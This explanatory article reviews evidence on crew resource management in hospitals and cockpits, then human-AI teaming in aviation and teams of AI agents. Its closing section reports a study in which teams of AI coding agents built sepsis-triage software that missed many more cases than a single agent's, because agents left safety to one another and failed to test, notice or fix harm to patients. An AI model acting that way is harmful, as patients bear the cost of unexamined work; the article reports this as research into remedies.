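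The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Nielsen and colleagues use a "design effect" to show how much information a study loses when patients in the same hospital have similar outcomes:

design effect = 1 + (deliveries per hospital − 1) × correlation within hospitals

The correlation was only 0.015, but with about 1,390 deliveries per hospital after the training, the design effect was about 22. The 20,863 deliveries in that period therefore gave only as much information as about 950 independent ones. Nielsen and colleagues calculated that a future trial would need 11 to 13 hospitals in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a 40 per cent reduction in harm.

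The researchers also suspected that they had stopped collecting results too early. Staff had four months to adopt the new habits, and the researchers then collected results for five months. At the Boston hospital that coordinated the trial, harm seemed to take 9 to 12 months to fall. However, that hospital was not part of the randomised comparison, and several of the researchers part-owned a company that was going to provide team training.

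*Effect of obstetric team training on team performance and medical technical skills* describes a Dutch trial with more hospitals. Researchers randomly assigned the obstetric departments of 24 hospitals to a day of team training in a simulation centre or to no such training. More than six months later, they tested the departments with unannounced simulated emergencies, and the trained teams performed better. In 2017 the researchers reported results for real patients. Their combined measure of complications was no lower in the trained hospitals, but injuries to babies whose shoulders had become stuck were about half as common. This suggests that training may help most with emergencies that staff have specifically practised.

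### Deaths after surgery in the veterans' hospitals

The strongest evidence that team training saves lives comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Neily, Mills and colleagues studied 182,409 operations at 108 of its hospitals between 2006 and 2008 (*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, 2010). By the end of that period, 74 of the hospitals had begun team training and the other 34 had not.

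Each hospital spent two months preparing and then closed its operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another over safety risks and to use checklists for briefings before each operation and debriefings after it. Trainers coached each hospital by telephone four times over the following year.

Neily and colleagues compared deaths within 30 days of surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Mortality fell by 18 per cent in the trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the untrained ones. The table converts these percentages into numbers of deaths.

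| | Trained hospitals (74) | Untrained hospitals (34) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, before | 17 | 15 |
| Relative fall | 18% | 7% |
| Fewer deaths per 1,000 operations | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, after | 14 | 14 |

Deaths therefore fell by about three per 1,000 operations in the trained hospitals and by one per 1,000 in the untrained hospitals. The training might explain the difference of two deaths per 1,000 operations, or one in every 500.

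The training may have prevented fewer than two deaths per 1,000 operations. The trained hospitals started with a higher death rate than the untrained ones, and both groups finished at 14 per 1,000. A hospital with an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year whatever it does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. To reduce this problem, Neily and colleagues matched trained and untrained hospitals that had similar death rates, complication rates, size and complexity at the start. In the matched comparison, the death rate fell about 50 per cent more in the trained hospitals. If the trained hospitals' fall of three deaths per 1,000 operations was also 50 per cent more than they would have achieved without training, the training would account for about one of those three, with a margin of error from roughly 0.3 to 1.6.

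That "50 per cent" is easy to misread. Mortality in the trained hospitals fell by 18 per cent, but *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a later review, reports that it fell by almost 50 per cent.

The result also depends on the matching. Before matching, the death rate fell to 0.82 of its earlier level in the trained hospitals and to 0.93 in the untrained ones. The ratio of these figures is 0.88, and the published margins of error imply a range of roughly 0.75 to 1.04. Since that range includes 1, the unmatched figures alone do not rule out that the two groups improved equally.

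The years compared also differed between the groups. Neily and colleagues compared 2006 with 2007 for every untrained hospital, but 2007 with 2008 for 32 of the trained ones. If something else made surgery safer in 2008, such as a better drug or a new rule, the benefit would appear only in the trained group's results.

Neily and colleagues emphasise a "dose-response" pattern. Each additional quarter in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations, and hospitals that reported more briefings and debriefings also had fewer deaths. An effective programme could produce this pattern, but so could differences between the hospitals, which did not enter at random. Regional directors chose their preferred dates according to how ready their hospitals were, so the early starters may have been better run. The hospitals also reported their own briefings, and nobody audited the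 reports. Neily and colleagues argue that inaccurate reports would only hide an effect, which is true if the errors were random, but not if well-run hospitals both kept better records and lost fewer patients.

The administration could have avoided much of this doubt by training the hospitals in random order. It already planned to spread the programme over two years, so no hospital would have missed the training.

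Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011) reported in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* that surgical complications fell too. Their follow-up study covered 119,383 operations at 74 hospitals, according to *Medical Team Training and Surgical Morbidity* (Socha, 2012). But it examined the same programme over the same years as the earlier study, using the same database, so it has the same weaknesses and is not independent confirmation.

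If the programme did save lives, it may have been because teams found and fixed practical problems, rather than because juniors challenged their seniors. Surgical teams told the researchers that briefings had revealed a patient on blood-thinning drugs, a patient who still needed a heart assessment, and missing equipment. At debriefings, they arranged for broken instruments to be repaired.

### Two Dutch studies of intensive care

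Two studies of intensive care in the Netherlands reached opposite conclusions about a two-day CRM course. *Crew Resource Management in the Intensive Care Unit* (Haerkens, Kox and colleagues, 2015) followed 7,271 patients in one large unit for three years. Serious complications fell from 67.1 per 1,000 patients in the year before the training to 50.9 in the final year. The ratio of actual deaths to the number expected given how ill the patients were fell from 0.72 to 0.60.

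The unit also reported that the share of cardiac arrest patients it successfully resuscitated rose from 19 to 67 per cent. These percentages are based on very few patients, about 4 of 21 in the first year and 6 of 9 in the last. The larger change was the fall in the number of patients who had an arrest.

The study had no untrained unit for comparison, so other changes could explain the improvement, such as the trained unit's move to a new location early in the final year. Haerkens, a surgeon and former air force pilot, had also founded an organisation that promotes patient safety measures.

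Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues (2016), in *Crew resource management training in the intensive care unit*, trained three intensive care units and paired each with a similar untrained one for comparison. They matched the units on size, number of doctors and staff's views of safety, among other things, as they explain in their earlier protocol, *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training* (Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2011).

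Staff in the trained units liked the course and said afterwards that they behaved differently. They also became more open about errors and more satisfied with their jobs. But observers made about 1,000 half-hour visits and found no change in how much staff communicated about their work. Among about 8,000 patients, deaths, readmissions and length of stay did not improve compared with the untrained units.

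The gap between what staff reported and what observers saw is a reason to doubt studies that rely on questionnaires. But the gap may also exist because the observers counted how much people said, and a team that communicates better may need fewer words. Three trained units are also too few to detect a modest effect on deaths.

Safety culture also improved in the untrained units. Without these units for comparison, Kemper and colleagues might have credited the course with an improvement that was happening anyway. The single-unit study had no such comparison, so it could have made this mistake. But that unit also did much more after the course than the units in the three-unit study. A group of doctors and nurses spent a year turning the course's lessons into checklists and briefings, the whole staff practised in simulations, and new employees took the course. In the three-unit study, each unit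 chose its own projects and could get only one more day of help from the instructors.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist includes some of the same habits on a single page. Staff go through its 19 items in three pauses. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, and check for allergies, a difficult airway and the risk of heavy bleeding. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses say what might go wrong. Before the patient leaves the theatre, a nurse confirms aloud that nobody has left a swab or instrument inside the patient, and the team agrees what the recovery staff need to watch for.

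Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a surgical safety checklist in a study of more than 7,600 patients at eight hospitals, from Toronto to the Tanzanian town of Ifakara (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). Complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent and deaths in hospital from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, according to The Hospitalist's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths*.

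Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and nearly all of Ontario's did so within a short time. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and Saskin, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they introduced it. The data covered 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Surgical safety checklists may not improve patient outcomes after all*. None of the outcomes improved significantly. Adjusted mortality was 0.71 per cent before and 0.65 per cent after, a difference that could be due to chance.

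Supporters of the checklist prefer the explanation that hospitals used it poorly. Ontario's hospitals had to publish how often they used it, and they reported using it almost every time. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted this in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A nurse can tick all 19 boxes while the surgeon is still washing, without the team having talked. A 2012 study by van Klei, summarised in Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World*, supports Leape's view, because patients did better when staff completed the whole checklist than when they completed only part or none of it. But staff may also skip items when a patient is bleeding to death, so some patients with incomplete checklists may have died because they were sicker.

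Chance can explain less of the difference between the 2009 and Ontario results. If about half the patients in the 2009 study had their operations before their hospitals adopted the checklist, roughly 57 of them died, compared with about 30 afterwards. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance if patients' outcomes were independent of each other, although eight hospitals are a small sample. The Ontario study was big enough to detect a fall in deaths of about 15 per cent, so it was very unlikely to have missed a halving. It could have missed a fall of 5 or 10 per cent, which would still save many lives across a country.

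Death rates after surgery may also fall for unrelated reasons, as they did in the veterans' hospitals that had not received the training. In a simple before-and-after study, any such fall would make the checklist look more effective than it was. But an existing trend is unlikely to have halved deaths within the single year of the 2009 study.

Regression to the mean is a greater problem in studies of hospitals that volunteer, because a run of deaths may prompt them to do so. It matters less when a whole province adopts the checklist, because the province includes hospitals that have just had a good year as well as those that have just had a bad one. Ontario's patients were also much less likely to die even before the checklist was introduced, so it had fewer deaths to prevent.

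South Carolina tried to address poor use of surgical safety checklists. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues offered a twelve-part programme to every hospital in the state that performed surgery, which they describe in *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change*. Each participating hospital formed a team of clinicians and executives to lead the work. Haynes and others reported in 2017 that the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent between 2010 and 2013 in the 14 hospitals that finished the programme, while it rose from 3.50 to 3.71 per cent in the state's other 44 hospitals.

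This suggests that the checklist can work when a hospital introduces it carefully. But hospitals chose whether to join, and only about a quarter of them finished the twelve-part programme. A hospital whose managers can complete it may be improving its surgery in other ways too.

Other studies of the checklist have had equally mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 of them, includes an American study in which infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent while overall mortality hardly changed. That study tested infection rates in seven kinds of surgery, and only the rate for bowel surgery improved significantly.

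### What the reviews found

*A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined 20 studies from acute care. Staff rated the courses 4.25 out of 5. The training had a large effect on knowledge (d = 1.05) and behaviour (d = 1.25), but a small effect on attitudes (d = 0.22). There was too little evidence to show that it helped patients or had lasting effects.

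In aviation, training had a large effect on attitudes but only a medium effect on knowledge. Hospital staff may already have agreed with the ideas, as they did in the Dutch intensive care units, which would leave less room for a course to change their minds.

Hughes and colleagues (2016) analysed a much wider collection of 129 studies of team training in health care and found benefits at all four Kirkpatrick levels, with effect sizes from 0.37 to 0.89. Buljac-Samardzic, Doekhie and van Wijngaarden (2020), in *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care*, summarise the conclusion as "a strong potential" for improving patients' outcomes. The two meta-analyses differ partly because Hughes and colleagues included many kinds of team training and combined many kinds of result. Combining studies also doesn't correct their faults. If most of them have no untrained comparison group,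 the combined figure is more precise but may still be too high.

Buljac-Samardzic and her co-authors reviewed 297 studies published between 2008 and 2018, and graded many of those on CRM as low-quality evidence. A common weakness is that researchers measure only attitudes. In *Does classroom-based crew resource management training have an effect on attitudes*, Chan, So and colleagues (2016) surveyed 164 hospital staff in Hong Kong before and after a short course. Nurses' answers changed significantly on 20 of 22 items and doctors' on only 9, and the researchers suggested that doctors might be less receptive. But the sample included 139 nurses and only 25 doctors, so a change of the same size was much less likely to be statistically significant among the doctors. Doctors' average score rose more than nurses' (0.76 points against 0.34) on whether they would speak up about a problem "regardless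 of who might be affected".

More recent work has not settled the matter. In *Data-driven coaching to improve statewide outcomes in CABG*, researchers in Brazil reported 61.7 per cent lower mortality after heart bypass surgery when surgical teams were trained in non-technical skills and coached. But they compared the results only with earlier ones, and the hospitals had also joined a registry that tracked their results. The researchers credit New York State's publication of surgical results with a 65.7 per cent fall in deaths, so measurement alone might account for much of the Brazilian improvement.

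### Which parts of the training matter?

In the more successful programmes, doctors and nurses trained together, senior staff supported the work, and teams had a specific routine to carry out, such as a briefing before every operation. Somebody also kept working with the teams for months after the course.

| Programme | Routine that staff adopted | Support after the course | Compared with | Effect on patients |
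|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' hospitals | Briefings and debriefings with checklists | Coaching for a year | Untrained hospitals, not randomised | Fewer deaths |
| Haerkens and colleagues' unit | Briefings, debriefings and checklists | In-house team and simulations for a year | Its own earlier results | Fewer complications and deaths |
| South Carolina | Surgical checklist | Twelve-part programme | Hospitals that did not finish it | Fewer deaths |
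| Nielsen and colleagues' labour wards | Defined work teams and an emergency team | Four months to train and adopt it | Untrained hospitals, randomised | No clear difference |
| Kemper and colleagues' units | Projects that each unit chose | One day of advice and an in-house team | Matched untrained units | No difference |

The three programmes with good results had more support but weaker comparisons, and either difference could explain why they look better than the other two. None of the five programmes combined long support with random assignment, so the table cannot separate the two explanations.

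A randomised trial in surgery by Duclos and colleagues, *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, did not find a benefit either. Deaths fell in both the trained and the untrained hospitals, with no significant difference between them. The margin of error was wide enough to include both a large benefit and a large harm.

There is some evidence that the gains fade when the support ends. The same review describes a study by Forse and colleagues in which the surgical death rate fell from 2.7 to 1 per cent after team training but rose to 1.5 per cent a year later. Buljac-Samardzic and her co-authors cite a programme in which operations on the wrong part of the body and objects left inside patients became rarer, then increased again after 14 months without further training. Such events are so uncommon that a few cases could produce this pattern by chance. But improvements in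 pilots' attitudes also fade, and airlines retrain their crews regularly.

A few studies have tried to isolate the effects of individual parts of team training, with conflicting results. *Didactic and simulation nontechnical skills team training to improve perinatal patient outcomes* compared three small hospitals. One received classroom teaching, one received classroom teaching and simulation, and one received neither. Only the hospital with simulation improved significantly, by 37 per cent on a score for harm to mothers and babies. But each method was tried in only one hospital, so other differences between the hospitals could explain the result. In a randomised study by Clay-Williams and colleagues, which Buljac-Samardzic and colleagues rate as high-quality evidence, classroom teaching alone improved knowledge and teamwork, but classroom teaching followed by simulation did not.

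Bliss and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the course from that of the checklist. According to Patient Safety Solutions, 23.6 per cent of earlier surgical patients had a complication or other adverse event, compared with 15.9 per cent when the team had only taken the course and 8.2 per cent when it also used a checklist. Taken at face value, the course and the checklist each account for about half of the improvement. But the first group came from past records, and teams that used the checklist may have been more careful anyway. Separating the two effects would require randomly assigning hospitals to the course, the checklist, both or neither.

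The clearest test of a single CRM lesson used a simulation rather than patients. In *Improved recognition of ineffective chest compressions* (2017), Haffner, Mahling and colleagues randomly assigned 57 final-year medical students to ten minutes of computer-based teaching on either CRM or ethics. Each student then led a simulated resuscitation in which a helper deliberately gave chest compressions that were too fast and too shallow. Of the 31 students taught CRM, 11 corrected the helper, compared with 2 of the 26 taught ethics. The other 20 in the CRM group did not, although they were in charge and had just been taught to cross-check.

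## How would crews work with AI in the cockpit?

Airline pilots have handed much of their flying to automatic systems for decades, and since the early 1990s some CRM courses have taught them how to use these systems. The advice resembles the rules for working with a colleague. When one pilot changes the route or altitude in the flight management computer, the crew is taught to verify the change and acknowledge it aloud. The courses also advise crews to fly by hand instead of reprogramming the computer when the workload is high or the airspace is congested.

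Airlines also commonly have pilots call out the autopilot's mode, because the mode determines what the autopilot does with the numbers they enter. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators thought it likely that the crew had wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. In the mode that was active, the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times as steep. If one pilot had read out the mode as well as the number, the other might have caught the mismatch.

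Helmreich and colleagues reported that a "significant percentage" of pilots observed on ordinary flights did not verify changes or switch to manual flying as the courses advised. They gave no figure, so it is unclear how common this was. But some pilots were already skipping these steps when the computer did only what they had typed into it.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two first officers at the controls. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

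The pilot flying said he had the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The other pilot saw the climb and told him more than once to go back down. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. When the other pilot briefly took control, the pilot flying took it back without saying so.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling. Each Airbus pilot steers with a small sidestick, and moving one stick does not move the other, so the others could not easily see what the pilot flying was doing. Less than a minute before impact, the pilot flying told them that he had been holding the nose up for some time.

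Rank explains little of this, because the two men at the controls were both first officers and the one monitoring did speak up. They lacked a shared understanding of what the aircraft was doing and who was flying it, and the aircraft's design made one harder to reach. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed but did not clearly alert the pilots. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed became too low to be valid, and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action.

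Pollitt and colleagues say the accident spurred research that later changed the CRM syllabus, which now covers startle and surprise. The handover is the more direct lesson for designers of AI systems. The automation disconnected at the hardest moment of the flight, leaving control to pilots who had not been flying by hand and did not know why they suddenly had to.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

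Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it adequately. A pilot may overlook a problem because the system has not flagged it, or follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

The classic cockpit experiments are more than twenty years old. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator that displayed a false engine-fire message without the other indications of a real fire. All the pilots who received the message eventually shut the engine down. That may have been ordinary caution, since ignoring a real fire is worse than shutting down a healthy engine. But about two-thirds of them later remembered a supporting indication that had not been there, which is harder to excuse.

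*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), by the same group, compared two-pilot crews with pilots flying alone and found that the bias persisted in the crews. Teaching pilots about it made no measurable difference, and neither did on-screen prompts to verify what the automation showed. This gives reason to doubt that a CRM lesson on automation bias would solve the problem.

The opposite mistake is to ignore a system that is right. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies. If an aid is correct 95 per cent of the time in clear air but 60 per cent in icing, a pilot with calibrated trust follows it readily in clear air and looks for other evidence in icing. To do this, the pilot needs to know how reliable the aid is in each condition, not just on average.

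In John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with a neural network that advised them on ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw how confident it was at each moment. The pilots who saw its confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice, judged the aid's accuracy better, and were more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working. Such a display helps only if the confidence it shows is accurate. A system that showed high confidence when it was wrong would worsen pilots' bias toward trusting it.

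The European regulator, EASA (2026), warns that people may "over-trust or under-trust" an AI system's output. When EASA surveyed aviation professionals about eight imagined uses of AI, their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds rejected at least one use. They also worried that people would lose skills if AI took over their tasks, which matters for any design that relies on a pilot to take control when the AI cannot handle a situation.

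### One pilot awake

Manufacturers have proposed two ways of flying large airliners with fewer pilots in the cockpit. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are aboard, but one sleeps during part of the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole trip alone.

EASA commissioned research on both proposals. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examined the first through surveys, interviews, earlier studies and two sets of simulator experiments. Pilots can already take a "controlled rest" in their seats for up to 45 minutes, but the proposed solo periods would last two hours or more.

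In one experiment, 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep, and those flying alone were bored. The sleeping pilot would also be slow to help, because the grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. Most participants found it hard to wait out a fixed recovery period, and several thought it unrealistic to expect this of a captain woken by an emergency.

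One result was more favorable to the proposal. Crews handled a simulated engine fire as well after a solo period as they did without one. However, the experiment was small, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews also said it was difficult to work as a crew again after the solo period. The captain of Air France 447 faced a similar problem when he had to make sense of an emergency he had not seen begin.

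Rutten and colleagues concluded that the industry could not currently demonstrate "an equivalent level of safety" with normal two-pilot flying, which is a weaker claim than saying the idea is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several planned systems, so nobody could judge how well those would work. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the research reached a similar conclusion about single-pilot operations, using current cockpits as its reference. EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025).

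Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough to allow long periods with one pilot, if new systems, procedures and training support that pilot. AFM.aero expected Airbus to continue its research despite the pause in certification efforts (*European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns*, 2025).

Pilots' unions want two pilots at the controls throughout. The European Cockpit Association welcomed the study's key finding, saying it "could not be clearer", according to the magazine FLYER. The International Transport Workers' Federation, which also represents other aviation workers, calls any reduction in the number of pilots "cost-cutting sold as innovation" on its campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*.

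Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since manufacturers want to sell aircraft and unions want to protect jobs. The savings are less certain than either side may suggest. The stated aim is to need fewer pilots on long-haul flights, which often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. But Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer hours, and they found no sign of such a change.

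### Which parts of the second pilot's job could software do?

The second pilot does several jobs, and software is much closer to doing some of them than others. For the cruise phase of flight, the table draws on findings by Rutten and colleagues.

| Second pilot's job | What software could do | What the study left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the work | Fly an emergency descent or avoid another aircraft; prompt each step of a procedure | Working through a complex failure that needs substantial decisions |
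| Cross-checking | Check some predictable tasks | Checking other decisions, such as where to divert |
| Noticing that a pilot is unfit | Detect closed eyes, a missed response or illogical inputs | Recognising subtle or partial incapacity, and asking the pilot about it |
| Taking over | Keep the aircraft stable | Diverting the flight and telling controllers about the emergency |

The limit in the last row is not permanent. Some small aircraft already carry a system that can select an airport and land there if the pilot is incapacitated. Such a system would be harder to certify for an airliner, but the task is fairly well defined.

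Cross-checking is harder for software. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone during a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew found the mistake only when the resting pilot returned and the two worked through FORDEC, a decision method that many airlines teach. Software can compare a typed altitude with the cleared altitude because both are numbers. To check a choice of airport, it would need to identify the pilot's goal and the facts the pilot had overlooked.

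The researchers wanted a system that would detect a pilot's incapacity at least as well as a colleague, which they took to mean within 90 seconds on average. That figure comes from 1971 trials by Harper and colleagues in which some first officers never took over, so matching a human is a modest standard on final approach. The available sensors still did not meet it when the incapacity was subtle, and pilots are unlikely to accept intrusive sensors such as electrodes. Cabin crew could check the cockpit every 15 minutes, but they might arrive too late, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

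Software does have one clear advantage over a first officer. A warning system has no career to protect, so the chance that it gives a warning once it has detected an error can be close to 100 per cent. Suppose, hypothetically, that it detects 60 per cent of errors, always announces them, and has given so many false alarms that the captain acts on only 60 per cent of its warnings:

0.6 × 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.36

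The crew would then correct 36 per cent of the errors, compared with 41 per cent for the hypothetical first officer who notices most errors but mentions only half of those. Removing the fear of speaking up is of limited use if the system misses too many errors or the captain has learned to ignore it.

### Europe's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. The table follows the guidance that EASA published in 2024.

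| Level | What the AI system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Augments what the human can do | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the human choose between decisions or actions | Decides and acts |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out set tasks towards the human's goal and gives feedback | Directs, oversees and can override |
| 2B, collaboration | Works towards a shared goal, with tasks that can be reallocated in real time | Oversees and can override |
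| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Has no part in the operation |

A later summary adds Level 0, for systems that process information without any link to a decision. EASA describes only Level 2 as human-AI teaming. In its example of Level 2B, the pilot and the system descend the aircraft together. The system manages the speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages the attitude. Only one of them handles each task at a time, so the pilot leaves the throttles alone. The call "I have control" is based on the same principle, which the crew of Air France 447 stopped following.

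At Level 2 the human remains accountable and must be able to override the system at any time. But that ability is of little use to a pilot who has not noticed a problem. EASA acknowledges in its 2026 paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants regulators to ask whether people can realistically perform their expected role in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

The 2024 guidance also limits how critical an AI component may be. EASA would not at first accept systems that learn from labelled examples where either of the two most demanding levels of safety assurance is required. An AI system that replaced a pilot in an emergency would probably need one of those levels.

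These levels are not yet binding rules. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of that September the agency had not yet responded to them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA separately published draft guidance that extends to Level 3, where the human may be absent, and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

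### What the crew and the system would have to tell each other

Pollitt and colleagues want CRM to train crews explicitly to challenge and verify what an AI system produces. They also want it to teach pilots how to communicate with the system, avoid depending on it, and keep their authority. They list subjects for a future course but do not supply the phrases or drills that pilots would practise. EASA's guidance is more specific about the system, which must give pilots understandable and relevant information about how it reached its results, in time for them to use it.

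One existing candidate for such a partnership is FOR-DEC AI, which Ryan describes as a cockpit aid from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial that organises information, compares options and identifies uncertainty. The company says "the pilot remains the decision-maker", which would make the aid a Level 1 system.

Suppose that a crew with a sick passenger uses an aid of this kind at night, and it recommends the nearest of three airports. The principles suggest four things that the crew and the system would need to do:

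- **Ask.** The captain asks what the recommendation depends on. The display shows the weather report it used, the report's age, and the fact that it has no information about the runway lights.
- **Challenge.** The captain asks for the best case for the second airport. The first officer checks the lights with a controller, because asking the same system again might only repeat the same mistake.
- **Override.** The captain chooses the second airport, and the system accepts the choice without needing to be persuaded.
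- **Announce.** If the system is also controlling the aircraft, it reports any change it makes. If it has to hand back control, it states what has failed, what it is still doing and what the pilot must now do.

The last item matters most when pilots have little time to read. Pilots considering a diversion an hour away have time for a page of reasoning, but pilots who have just lost their airspeed readings need a few words. The message "Speeds disagree. You have control" would have given the Air France pilots more information than the disconnection alarm did, although nobody can know whether they would have acted on it.

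The first officer's check can also fail if both pilots rely on the same aid, since they may agree only because they have read the same screen. Crews would have to practise getting some facts from other sources, and instructors could test this by occasionally giving the simulator's AI system bad data. The 2001 experiment suggests that telling pilots about automation bias is unlikely to be enough.

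### Teammate or tool?

In a 2025 study cited by Pollitt and colleagues, Takacs and colleagues argue that pilots should treat AI as a full teammate. They expect it to take over most monitoring and routine work, leaving human pilots to handle unusual situations. If so, a crew would need to know what the system is doing, divide tasks with it and question it, as CRM already teaches people to do with one another. A pilot who sees the system as only an instrument might not think to cover its role when briefing a plan or to ask what it has left out.

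The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes the opposite case in *Human-Centered AI* (2022). He thinks that calling computers teammates encourages designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do differently, and obscures people's responsibility for the result. EASA uses the language of teaming but also distinguishes AI from people. Its guidance says that an AI system has a "situation representation" rather than situation awareness, and it keeps a human accountable at Level 2.

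Two pilots with different training and experience will often make different mistakes, while a fault in an AI model may recur on every aircraft that uses it. An airline can also ask a first officer why a warning came late, and retrain that person.

Calling the AI a "teammate" might make pilots more willing to question it, or it might give the AI the kind of standing that has made junior pilots slow to doubt a respected captain. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of crews the same software under different names, planting the same errors in it, and counting how many each group catches.

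## Do the same principles work in teams of people and AI agents?

Outside the cockpit, companies already use teams of AI agents, often with one agent dividing the work among the others. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that can also use tools to run code, edit files and send messages.

*Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a NASA paper by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, proposed extending CRM to automation. Researchers have since tested several of CRM's principles on AI agents, but mostly in teams with no people, so the results are only indirect evidence about mixed teams.

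### Roles: who is responsible for the whole?

A team of AI agents can divide its work neatly without making any agent responsible for the safety of the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), all running on the same model. The job was to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

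Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. That was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people, and even perfect choices would have broken the budget:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

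The agents therefore had to trade safety against cost, and the researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own therefore does not reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave.

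Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves to others a problem it would have dealt with if it were working alone. Teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Each programmer had one module to write, and the danger appeared only when the modules ran together.

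The researchers then changed how the team worked. A "safety lead" was one programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. A "safety document" set out the safety requirements before the manager divided the work. The table shows the estimated gains, in percentage points, over the ordinary team on the sepsis task.

| Arrangement | Extra cases caught | Gain left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
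|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The group chat's gain could be due to chance. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Similarly, all three men in the cockpit at Portland had heard the fuel figures, but the captain had given other work to the flight engineer, who normally monitored the fuel.

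Combining the lead and the document worked most reliably across both tasks, though it closed only part of the gap for one model on the news task. The explanation for the gap is less certain than the remedy, because on the news task, testing, noticing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

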